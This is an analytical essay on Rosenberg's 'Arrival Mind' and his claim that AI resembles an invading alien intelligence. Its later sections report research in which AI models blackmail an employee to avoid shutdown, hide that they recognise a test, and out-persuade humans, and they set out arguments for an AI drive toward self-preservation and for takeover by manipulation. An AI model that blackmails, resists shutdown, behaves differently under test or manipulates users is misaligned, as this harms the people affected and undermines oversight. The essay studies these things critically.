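# Louis Rosenberg's "Arrival Mind" and the comparison of AI to an alien intelligence

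## The book, its author and its reviewers

*Arrival Mind* (2020) is a picture book for adults by the American engineer Louis Rosenberg, with drawings by Anastasia Khmelevska. Over 36 pages, first in rhyme and then in prose, Rosenberg argues that people should fear a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) built on Earth as they would fear an alien intelligence on its way from space. He had made this case in talks and essays for some years before the book came out, and he has continued to make it since. He now uses the term "arrival mind paradox" to describe how people would dread a visitor from space but do not dread a mind built in a laboratory, which he thinks is more dangerous.

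Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work at about human level or above. A superintelligence has abilities that exceed those of humans in nearly every area. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value; a misaligned AI has goals that conflict with theirs. In *AI systems are being taught to master the game of humans*, a November 2023 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, Rosenberg defined sentience as a "sense of self" that gives a system subjective experience and also a will of its own. Many philosophers use the word for the capacity for experience alone. These definitions don't require the properties to occur together, and a superintelligence that feels nothing is at least conceivable. Rosenberg usually gives his imagined arrival all of them.

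### Rosenberg's earlier work

Rosenberg worked on virtual and augmented reality before he turned to AI. According to his VentureBeat author page, *Louis Rosenberg, Unanimous A.I*, he developed the first functional augmented reality system, which lays virtual objects over a person's view of the real world, at Stanford and the Air Force Research Laboratory in the early 1990s. He founded Immersion, an early virtual reality company, in 1993, and later Outland Research, which worked on augmented reality. Since 2014 he has run Unanimous AI, which sells software that applies swarm intelligence, the joint decision-making of a connected group such as a bee colony, to groups of people.

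The book's publicity describes Rosenberg as a well-known AI researcher. That is fair, though he has spent his career studying how machines sense people and act on their senses, and how groups make decisions. This background shows in *Arrival Mind*, where he worries about the machine's knowledge of people at least as much as its intelligence.

Rosenberg had also written fiction on the theme. *Writings*, his own list of publications, includes three graphic novels. In *Upgrade* (2012), an AI-powered metaverse (a shared virtual world) destroys humanity. *Eons* (2013) is about the future of humanity on Earth. *Monkey Room* (2014) is about the creation of a collective superintelligence and came out in the year he founded Unanimous AI.

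### The verse and the drawings

The story is told in just over two hundred words of verse, according to Nelson-Tyers's review, *Arrival Mind*, in the magazine Andromeda Spaceways. A mysterious "he" arrives on Earth and turns out to have come from software, not the sky. He dazzles everyone, and experts tell the public not to worry because his cleverness will benefit all. He has a billion eyes and ears, runs the power plants, factories and farms, and keeps track of what people do and say. People enjoy the convenience and come to depend on him. The narrator gives the moral in the past tense, when it is already too late: "We should have feared the arrival near / Just like an arrival far."

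Much of the book's argument is in Khmelevska's pictures. Kirkus Reviews (2020) describes a chalk style that begins in soft greys and pastels and darkens as "he", the AI, takes over, with giant eyes and tentacle-like cords that end up wrapped round the planet. BookLife adds that he has a television and a satellite dish for a head, and that the lettering looks like crayon, so that it all seems innocent at first. An actual alien also appears, with its arms crossed. Nelson-Tyers takes it to be annoyed that another intelligence got to Earth first, and finds it far more relatable than the AI. The image works well because it illustrates Rosenberg's thesis that an AI made on Earth is stranger than an alien from space.

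The people in the book have told one another that they will simply switch the AI off if it ever turns on them. When the time comes, they fail, and the reviewers differ over why. BookLife's reviewer writes that the humans lose their nerve. Nelson-Tyers describes bleak, inky pictures of people who try and fail. San Francisco Book Review's *Arrival Mind* (2020) concludes that pulling the plug is not simple if the AI can outsmart its makers.

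These readings describe different dangers. If people lose their nerve, the danger is dependence, because they have handed over the power and food supplies and cannot face doing without them. A machine of quite modest intelligence could put them in that position. If they try and fail, the danger is a machine that can resist them, which requires much greater abilities. The verse that BookLife's reviewer quotes and the stress on dependence in the earlier pages both favour loss of nerve, but two hundred words of rhyme are too few to settle the question.

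### The closing thoughts

After the verse, Rosenberg explains himself in several hundred words of prose under the heading "closing thoughts". He begins by explaining that an AI system makes millions of tiny changes to its own structure until an intelligence emerges, rather than following careful rules of behaviour written by engineers. Engineers feed it data about people, which he thinks teaches it to predict and influence people without making it any more like them.

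Rosenberg does not think anyone can stop AI from advancing, so he wants people to prepare for it. He would ban the commercial use of AI systems meant to manipulate people's decisions and views. He wants AI to guide people, not replace them, and warns against absolute dependence on a mind that will never think or feel as they do. The book ends with a list of non-profit organisations that work on the dangers of AI.

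Rosenberg's proposals fit the first half of the story better than its ending. A ban on manipulative AI would address the creature when it watches and persuades, but would do little about it once it runs the power plants. For that, Rosenberg offers only the general advice not to become too dependent.

### Publication, and a prize nomination

The book appears to have been self-published. Its publisher, Outland Pictures, shares the name "Outland" with Rosenberg's company Outland Research. The book was also reviewed by BookLife, whose review service was open only to self-published authors, according to Publishers Weekly's *BookLife Launches Paid Review Service for Self-Pubbed Books*.

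Sources give different publication dates for the book. Kirkus gives 23 August 2020, BookLife and Andromeda Spaceways give 25 October, and San Francisco Book Review and the book site Reedsy give 31 October. Kirkus and San Francisco Book Review list the same ISBN, so separate editions cannot explain the gap between August and October. The date of 1 December 2020 in Past Forward's *Arrival Mind*, a bookseller's entry, is for a separate hardcover edition with a different ISBN. Apple Books' *Arrival Mind* gives a release date of 31 December 2019, but the publisher's description on the same page places the book in 2020. The first hardcover most likely came out in late October 2020, and the August date may be an earlier plan.

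The description at Apple Books also says that the book was nominated for a "2020 Rhysling Award", a prize for science fiction and fantasy poetry. The nomination was for the 2021 award, which covered work from 2020. The Science Fiction Poetry Association's *Anthology Information* lists "Arrival Mind" among 98 nominated short poems, and it did not finish in the top three. The association's members choose the nominees, according to its *2021 Speculative Poetry Award Results* (2021), so the nomination shows that some people who read and write such poetry admired the verse. The Apple Books description also calls the book "award-winning" but names no award that it won.

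On Reedsy, the publisher promises 20% of profits to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to protect humanity from AI and other dangerous technologies, and presents the hardcover as a conversation starter for the coffee table. Both suggest that Rosenberg meant the book for campaigning at least as much as for literature.

### The reviews

All five reviewers liked the book. Kirkus found the verse entertaining and its message sharp, enjoyed the jabs at social media and at people's obliviousness to AI in advertising, and thought the prose at the back was less fun but still effective. San Francisco Book Review gave it five stars out of five and connected the story to the smart televisions and phones that readers already own. On Reedsy, Mukherjee rated *Arrival Mind* a "must read" and called it the clearest description of AI she had come across. Nelson-Tyers described it as a thesis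 in miniature and said that if Rosenberg's aim was to draw people into a deeper conversation, he had done an excellent job.

The only real complaint came from BookLife's reviewer, who objected that the story never specifies what could go wrong, and so reads more like an inspired public service announcement than a developed tale. The reviewer thought the concrete explanations in the closing thoughts made up for this. The objection is a good one, and it applies to more than the storytelling. A reader who finishes the verse knows that the humans depended on the AI and could not switch it off, but not what it then did to them or why it would want to.

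Four of the five outlets take money from authors, which bears on how much their praise is worth. Kirkus marks its review as part of Kirkus Indie, a programme in which authors buy their reviews. Picture book reviews now start at $399, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Kirkus Indie*. The company does not guarantee a favourable review, but an author who gets a bad one can keep it off the site. BookLife also charges $399 and keeps each review private until the person who submitted the book releases it. Every BookLife review includes a positive one-sentence "takeaway" and production grades between A+ and C, which makes the five As for *Arrival Mind* somewhat less impressive. Reedsy charged a flat $50 to put a book before its reviewers, according to Publishers Weekly's *Helping Authors Find Their Readers* (2021).

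According to its *Sponsored Review*, San Francisco Book Review sells reviews from $199 and does not label them differently from its other reviews. It also reviews books for free, mainly within 90 days of publication, and its review of *Arrival Mind* appeared in the December 2020 issue, within that window. The five-star review may therefore have been free, but readers cannot tell. Andromeda Spaceways, an Australian magazine of science fiction, fantasy and horror, does not appear to sell reviews.

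This doesn't make the reviewers dishonest, but an author can keep a negative review from being published at Kirkus and BookLife, so the absence of negative reviews there is little evidence of the book's quality. BookLife's criticism deserves more attention than its grades because the author could have withheld it and didn't. Nelson-Tyers's review is the most independent, and its praise is useful to readers because it is what I would call conditional. She credits the book with starting a conversation but leaves open whether Rosenberg is right.

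No AI researcher appears to have reviewed the book. Its reviewers were judging a picture book and took Rosenberg's word on the technical points. Mukherjee writes that she was terrified to learn that training an AI on human behaviour will teach it to manipulate people without giving it their moral checks. Rosenberg does say roughly that, but the reviews provide no evidence about whether this claim about machine learning is true.

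### The argument from 2016 to 2023

Rosenberg's alien was originally a board-game player. In April 2016, in *Reading Humanity*, he wrote about AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. He focused on the published finding that AlphaGo could predict a human player's next move 57% of the time. He asked what someone could do with such foresight in a business deal or a political campaign, and treated the restriction to Go as an implementation detail. This is a large extrapolation from a game with fixed rules and thousands of recorded matches. *Are we destined to be out-played by A.I.?* (Rosenberg, 2016), published that July, describes a flying saucer landing in Times Square and an alien stepping out with a Go board. The alien has spent years studying how humans play, but humans have had no chance to study the alien. Rosenberg later dropped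 the board game from the argument but kept this imbalance in knowledge.

By the following summer, Rosenberg was describing the alien as a mind with its own purposes. On 18 August 2017 he spoke at TEDxKC in Kansas City, to an audience that Unanimous AI's *New Hope For Humans in an A.I. World* puts at more than 4,000. Startland News' *TEDxKC speaker Louis Rosenberg* (2017) reported that he told them an alien intelligence was heading for humanity at breakneck speed, then said it would be a sentient AI from a research lab at Google, Facebook or a leading university. His proposed response at the time was a human "hive mind", the kind of system his company builds.

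*Arrival Mind* followed in 2020. The same publisher released a second picture book, *One of Us*, with art by Olha Bondarenko, in July 2021. It is about the morality of building machines that think and feel, according to Adlibris' description.

Rosenberg brought the comparison to a larger public in two 2022 essays. The first appeared in Big Think in February. The second, *Prepare for arrival*, appeared in VentureBeat. Huffman (2022) dates it 14 May in *Quote of the day*, a blog post that reproduces its ending. The essays share whole passages with each other, and some with the book's closing thoughts, including the line that engineers train AI "to know humans, not to be human". In both essays, Rosenberg identifies the picture book's "he" as the first AGI. The publisher's description refers instead to superintelligence, a stronger claim, and the verse is too short to show which is meant.

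The name "Arrival Mind Paradox" came last. Rosenberg's list of writings shows two essays with the phrase in their titles, published in VentureBeat on 22 October 2023 and in the online magazine Predict on 30 October. In the November essay for Imagining the Digital Future, Rosenberg explains the phrase again and writes that over the previous decade he had found the comparison with an alien arrival the most effective way to convey how large the risks are.

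## Why Rosenberg expects an AI trained on human data to be alien

Rosenberg never sets out his argument in steps, but his essays of 2022 and 2023 rely on four premises:

1. Engineers do not write an AI's mind as a set of rules. It emerges from a vast number of small automatic adjustments, and its workings are too complex for people to understand.
2. Human data teaches an AI "to know humans, not to be human", so it will not share human feelings or values.
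3. Every intelligent creature puts its own interests first, and an AI will do the same.
4. The AI will be sentient.

Rosenberg concludes that the first AGI will be a rival to people. In Big Think he wrote that it was unlikely to be evil or sadistic, but that its values "will be nothing like ours". In the 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, he changed "will" to "could", which makes the claim much easier to defend.

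### Premise 1: nobody can understand how the AI works

Rosenberg describes training accurately. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called parameters, which start at random values. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then calculates a penalty, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.7 when p is 0.5. For each parameter, an algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the penalty, then adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction.

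After training on trillions of words, the model predicts text well, but nobody has written down how it does so. Developers then train it further with example conversations and rewards for good answers, which change the parameters in the same gradual way.

People who build these systems agree that they don't understand them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". But Rosenberg went further in 2022, claiming that the workings are "far too complex for us to comprehend", and researchers have made progress in understanding them since then.

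Much of the recent work concerns neurons, the small units in a network that respond to patterns in its input. Researchers long thought that most neurons did several unrelated jobs. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 90% of the neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.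 A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found much the same by different methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person can still interpret them.

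This is a long way from understanding a whole model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or piece of a word, but the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is more to interpret in a larger model even if each neuron can be understood. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs.

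Another method translates a model's internal state directly into English instead of examining its neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. The first copy was rewarded for descriptions that contained enough information to rebuild the state. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Other methods corroborated this finding. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description may still be wrong.

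The companies have scaled back their hopes of fully explaining how their models work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor just by reading what they write.

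Rosenberg was right that an AI's workings are not designed and not fully understood, but wrong to treat them as closed to investigation. Opacity also doesn't make a mind alien. People can't read their neighbours' neurons, yet they trust their neighbours partly because they have good reason to think other human minds resemble their own. Any good reason to think an AI's mind resembles a human one has to come from its training.

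### Premise 2: an AI will know humans without being like them

Rosenberg's best example is a machine that people have taught to say "life is precious". In Big Think, he writes that it will say this "not because it necessarily shares these human-like feelings" but because it is skilled at seeming human. The example conflates three abilities that a machine could have separately.

A machine can predict human values. Given the words "life is", it can rate "precious" as a likely continuation because people often write that. A machine can also act on a value, for example by rejecting a cheaper ambulance schedule because more patients would die. It is less clear what it means for a machine to have a value. It could mean that the machine feels something when a person dies, or that protecting life is a stable aim that still guides it when nobody is checking and when another aim conflicts with it.

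Rosenberg is clearly right that predicting a value does not guarantee feeling it or having a stable aim to uphold it. A con artist knows what a lonely widow cares about and uses that to rob her. But Rosenberg's example is about whether the machine has the feeling, and safety depends much more on whether it has the stable aim. An ambulance scheduler that never traded lives for money would be safe in this respect even if it felt nothing, and deep sorrow would not make it safe if it did trade them.

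Rosenberg also argues in VentureBeat that a mind linked to sensors all over the world would perceive so differently from people that it could not share their morals. This argument is weak, because people blind from birth perceive very differently from sighted people and have much the same morals. The gap Rosenberg imagines is far wider, but he gives no reason to think that values follow from the senses at all.

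The main argument against Rosenberg starts from the fact that a language model writes out the text it predicts. When it continues the speech of a patient and honest adviser, it gives patient and honest advice, whereas a program that forecasts a Go player's next move only predicts what someone else will do. For a language model, knowing humans and behaving like them are therefore much less separate than Rosenberg's slogan implies. Later training can then make a character like this adviser the model's usual one.

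There is good evidence that models pick up human-like concepts. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked AI models millions of times which of three objects was the odd one out, drawing from a set of 1,854. The dimensions that best explained the answers were mostly easy to interpret and resembled those behind human judgements. Rosenberg could accept all of this, since sorting objects as people do is a way of knowing humans, and the study did not test whether the models would act in anyone's interests.

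Research on how AI models behave is more relevant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which an AI agent can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something unethical. In one, the agent learns from company emails that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the agent down. Some models blackmailed him. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

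| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

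The last row is the most interesting because the training looked nothing like the tests. In the advice chats, a person had the dilemma and the AI only talked it through with them, yet what the AI learned carried over to a situation in which it had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19%.

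In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This suggests that training on human-style text can change how a model behaves, not only how it describes good character.

Kutasov and colleagues also think the original bad behaviour arose because the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories, much of it probably from science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. This explanation fits neither Rosenberg's view nor a comforting version of the opposite one. On this account, the blackmailer was a stock human character, the treacherous machine, which is also the subject of *Arrival Mind*.

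The results have limits. Anthropic studied its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Training directly on cases like the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but that model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, which suggests that training did not instill the character completely. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. This last limit matters because imitation of people accounts for less of a model's behaviour as developers rely more on rewards for finishing tasks.

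Researchers at Anthropic also disagree about how well such training generalizes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to fix ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults. Lindsey is gloomier, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

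In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future systems. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would, he says it would be a close call, but he would probably pick Claude.

Rosenberg rejects the idea that training on human data could make an AI think and act like people, writing "It will not." This is too strong for the systems that exist. Human data gives them human concepts and a range of human characters, good and bad, and developers can strengthen the good ones to some extent. But his warning that human data doesn't guarantee human values still holds, and people would want that guarantee before giving an AI control of power plants.

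### Premise 3: every intelligent creature puts itself first

Rosenberg's examples in Big Think range from the simplest insects to whales. In VentureBeat, he adds that an AI that behaves like other intelligent species will work "to maximize its prospects for survival".

Insects are a poor example for the premise that a thinking individual protects itself. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of its body, and the bee dies. Natural selection can favour this because workers seldom breed, and they pass on their genes mainly through the relatives they defend. Rosenberg, whose company models decision-making on bees, could reply that the hive is the self whose interests count. But then the premise would no longer be about a thinking individual, and he needs it to be in order to apply it to an AI.

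A deeper problem is that Rosenberg's examples, such as insects and whales, all come from a long line of ancestors that survived and reproduced, and an AI does not. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and elsewhere. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and holds that the ends come from somewhere else. In his view, humans want power and safety because competition shaped their ancestors, not because they are intelligent.

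The premise also fits poorly with the rest of Rosenberg's argument. He insists that an AI will be unlike any creature on Earth, then predicts its most important motive, a will to live, from what creatures on Earth are like. If human data did not affect the AI's motives, he would have even less reason to expect this one.

A better argument for the same conclusion does not rely on animals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and gather resources, because doing so usually helps it pursue the goal. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not dictate final goals, but he argues that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones.

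Suppose an AI has only one goal, and achieving it has value V. The probability of achieving it is p if the AI keeps running and q if someone switches it off. Resisting shutdown then gives the AI a better expected outcome whenever (p − q)V is greater than the value lost by resisting. This calculation gives no value to survival itself, and the goal could be as ordinary as sorting invoices.

The sum also shows when the argument fails. If a replacement would do the job equally well, p equals q and the AI gains nothing by resisting. If the AI cares about honesty, or about respecting its operators' decisions, resisting may sacrifice far too much of what it values. Omohundro and Bostrom describe a pressure towards self-preservation, which other values can outweigh.

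Similar reasoning appears in the blackmail tests. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, a model assigned the goal of serving American interests writes that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability" and decides to threaten Kyle. It gives no sign of valuing its life for its own sake. After training on the advice chats, a model in the same position considers blackmail, rejects it and accepts the shutdown as the company's legitimate decision. These tests are closer to the danger Rosenberg has in mind than anything about whales, but they offer only modest support for Omohundro and Bostrom, since the researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model, and it may have been acting out a familiar plot.

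### Premise 4: the AI will be sentient

Rosenberg expects AI systems to be superintelligent and sentient by 2040. In the 2023 essay, he says that making today's language models larger will not be enough, and that sentience will probably require new basic designs. He finds attention schema theory, from the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, the most compelling theory.

Rosenberg says a brain constantly shifts its attention, perhaps from a lion in the grass to the wind on the face to a pang of hunger, and keeps a simplified model of where its attention is going. It then treats that model as a person, which creates the impression of a self that has intentions and directs the attention. Rosenberg thinks brains do this because they first evolved to do it to others and then applied the same process to themselves. Someone watching a lion needs to know whether it is looking at them or at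 the deer between them, and it helps to see the lion as a creature that wants something.

If this theory is right, an engineer might make an AI sentient by giving it a model of its own attention. Rosenberg admits that it is "just one theory and there are many others". Even if its premises are accepted, the theory is better at explaining why a system would believe it has experiences than at showing that it does. Critics of such theories often raise this point.

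His view that sentience needs a new design is also open to doubt, because training can produce structures that nobody planned. Anthropic reports an "emergent mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts which don't appear in its output. This workspace is not an attention schema, and it does not show that Claude feels anything. But if it could emerge without an engineer adding it, a model of attention might too.

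The argument about danger doesn't require settling any of this. Rosenberg defines sentience as subjective experience combined with a will of one's own, and the argument depends only on the will. Attention schema theory explains how a brain comes to see itself as having intentions, but it doesn't account for a will in the sense he needs. The lion is interested in the deer because it is hungry, not because it has a model of its own attention.

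A superintelligence whose goal conflicted with people's would be dangerous even if it had no experiences, just as AlphaGo could beat a champion without wanting anything in the human sense. A sentient one would be much less dangerous if its goals were compatible with theirs. Rosenberg comes close to saying this in the 2023 essay when he asks, "If their goals are misaligned with ours, what chance do we have?"

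This counts against the remedy Rosenberg bases on the premise, a worldwide ban on research that pushes AI towards sentience until people know better whether they can ensure a good outcome. There may be other reasons for such a ban, including the welfare of the machines, but it would not have prevented the blackmail of Kyle, which required only a language model with an assigned goal and access to email.

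## Whether an AI built here is more dangerous than visitors from space

In his October 2023 essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg defines the arrival mind paradox as "the fact that we fear the arrival of the wrong aliens". He claims that a superintelligent AI built on Earth would "arguably" be more dangerous than intelligent aliens from another planet, and that people would nevertheless fear the aliens more. If both claims are true, people are making a mistake, but this isn't strictly a paradox, because it isn't contradictory to fear the lesser danger more.

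### Comparing the AI with a fleet

Rosenberg asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted alien ships five to ten years away from Earth. Some people would argue that the visitors come in peace, but he thinks most would demand preparations for an invasion, and that the world would work together on its defences as never before. He says people have already spotted an alien superintelligence coming from a corporate research lab, but are not making similar preparations.

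"More dangerous" could mean a greater overall risk or greater harm on arrival. The overall risk is the probability of an arrival multiplied by the harm to expect if it happens. Nobody has spotted an alien fleet, so AI is the greater risk on probability alone. In *Malware from Space*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) makes the same judgement: "I think we're more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs." This is a good reason to worry more about AI, but it doesn't depend on how alien an AI's mind is. Rosenberg's thought experiment assumes that the fleet is coming, so the question is which would do more harm once it arrived.

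Rosenberg's best point is that the AI would know more about people than visitors from space would. It would have learned about them in training, and it could learn more from its conversations. He wrote in 2022 that people would be terrified if creatures in spaceships understood them this well. But the difference may be smaller than he thinks. Earth has been leaking radio broadcasts into space for about a century, and visitors could have studied them. In his 2016 story, the alien with the Go board had studied human play for years before it landed.

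The AI would also start out inside human computer networks, whereas visitors would have to break in. A company could make the AI look friendly by giving it a celebrity's face and voice, but visitors would first have to learn what people find charming.

The fleet's great advantage is physical power. An interstellar ship needs an engine far beyond anything people can build. At a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram of the ship would have roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, about seven times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Visitors with such ships could destroy cities without knowing anything about human psychology. A new AI would have only its computers and whatever access people had given it, and would need to acquire any further power.

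The visitors might also be AIs. Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien* suggests that the universe's greatest intelligences may have grown out of biological civilisations, and that the change may take only a few hundred years. In that case, the fleet would bring a superintelligence that no human had trained.

Warning time doesn't clearly make either the AI or the aliens more dangerous. Governments could plan around the arrival date of a fleet moving at a known speed, but an AI has no such date, and people may not agree that it has arrived even when it has. However, AI also arrives in stages, so people can learn from weaker systems before they face stronger ones, which they couldn't do with a fleet.

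The strongest objection to the claim that an AI built here is more dangerous is that developers can choose its training, test it in staged situations such as the blackmail tests, and inspect its internal states before releasing it. They could do none of this with an alien fleet. A Scientific American article on how to respond to alien probes recommends a forum of experts in computing, physics and strategy, and suggests that people might need their own AI to interpret the alien one.

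Rosenberg replies that researchers will try to build safeguards but "we can't assume that will protect us". In his 2022 essay for VentureBeat, he supports this with a Pew poll in which few professionals expected the industry to adopt meaningful ethical practices by 2030. He is right that safeguards may fail. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. But his claim compares the danger of AI with that of visitors from space, and safeguards that sometimes work are better than none. To defend the claim, he would have to show that safeguards make no difference, or that they make people so complacent that the safeguards do more harm than good.

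I think a narrower version of Rosenberg's claim is right. If two minds were equally powerful and hostile, the one that already understood people and ran on their networks would be more dangerous. But nobody knows in advance that an AI will be hostile, and people have some influence over whether it is. If the intentions of both were unknown, an alien fleet would seem more dangerous to me than an AI.

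### How an AI could take control without weapons

Rosenberg is confident that a sentient superintelligence could subdue humanity without nuclear weapons or killer robots, by manipulating people into serving its interests. He often compares such an AI to a skilled salesperson. A good salesperson talks with the customer instead of handing over a brochure. They start with friendly chat, slip in a pitch, then listen to the customer's objections and work to overcome them. An AI could do the same with far more information about the customer, and perhaps while reading emotions from their voice and face.

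Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, gives this danger, the AI manipulation problem, a more exact form. An AI system:

1. tries to influence a person
2. detects how the person reacts
3. adjusts its tactics to the reaction
4. repeats these steps until it achieves its objective.

Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and turns the heater on or off to reach a target. The AI would monitor a person instead of a house, and its target might be to sell a car for a sponsor. Rosenberg imagines someone in a coffeehouse wearing glasses that show a computer-generated couple at the next table, who look real and chat about their new car. If the wearer pays more attention when the engine comes up, the couple talk more about performance. They drop the subject of the sound system if the wearer's attention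 fades.

In his 2023 essay, Rosenberg explains how this sort of advertising could lead to a takeover. Meta had just announced chatbots based on celebrities, including Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton, which would use text at first and probably voices later. Rosenberg feared that companies would get people used to trusting machines that look and sound human. A superintelligence with its own goals could then use those assistants to influence people however it wanted.

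By January 2026, Rosenberg was describing AI as a "prosthetic" that people wear. In an essay on resilience, Rosenberg (2026) explains that a tool such as a bicycle amplifies what a person does and leaves the person in control. An assistant in someone's glasses or earbuds also influences the person, so it is hard to tell whether the user, the AI or the company behind it is in control. He expects AI to reshape society within four to seven years.

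The four steps also describe a good teacher, who watches a pupil's face and tries another explanation when the first one fails. So a feedback loop alone doesn't make a conversation manipulative. Whether it is manipulative also depends on whose objective the AI pursues, whether the person knows about that objective, and whether the AI is honest. Rosenberg mainly worries about loops that serve someone else's objective, but the four steps don't include that condition.

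### What persuasion experiments have found

Researchers have now tested much of this, at least in text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which later appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another, which strongly supports the point about the brochure.

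The results give much less support to Rosenberg's idea that the AI's knowledge of each person would make it so persuasive. Giving a model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to use lots of facts and evidence worked better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they had tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, but almost 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

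One part of the study came fairly close to Rosenberg's feedback loop. At each turn, a second model used the conversation so far to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively. But the system could read only what people typed, so this did not test an AI that also watches people's pupils.

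*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
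|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even after coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters were about four points behind. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Participants were bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. These results fit what Rosenberg calls "information asymmetry", in which an AI can overwhelm someone with facts they have no time to check.

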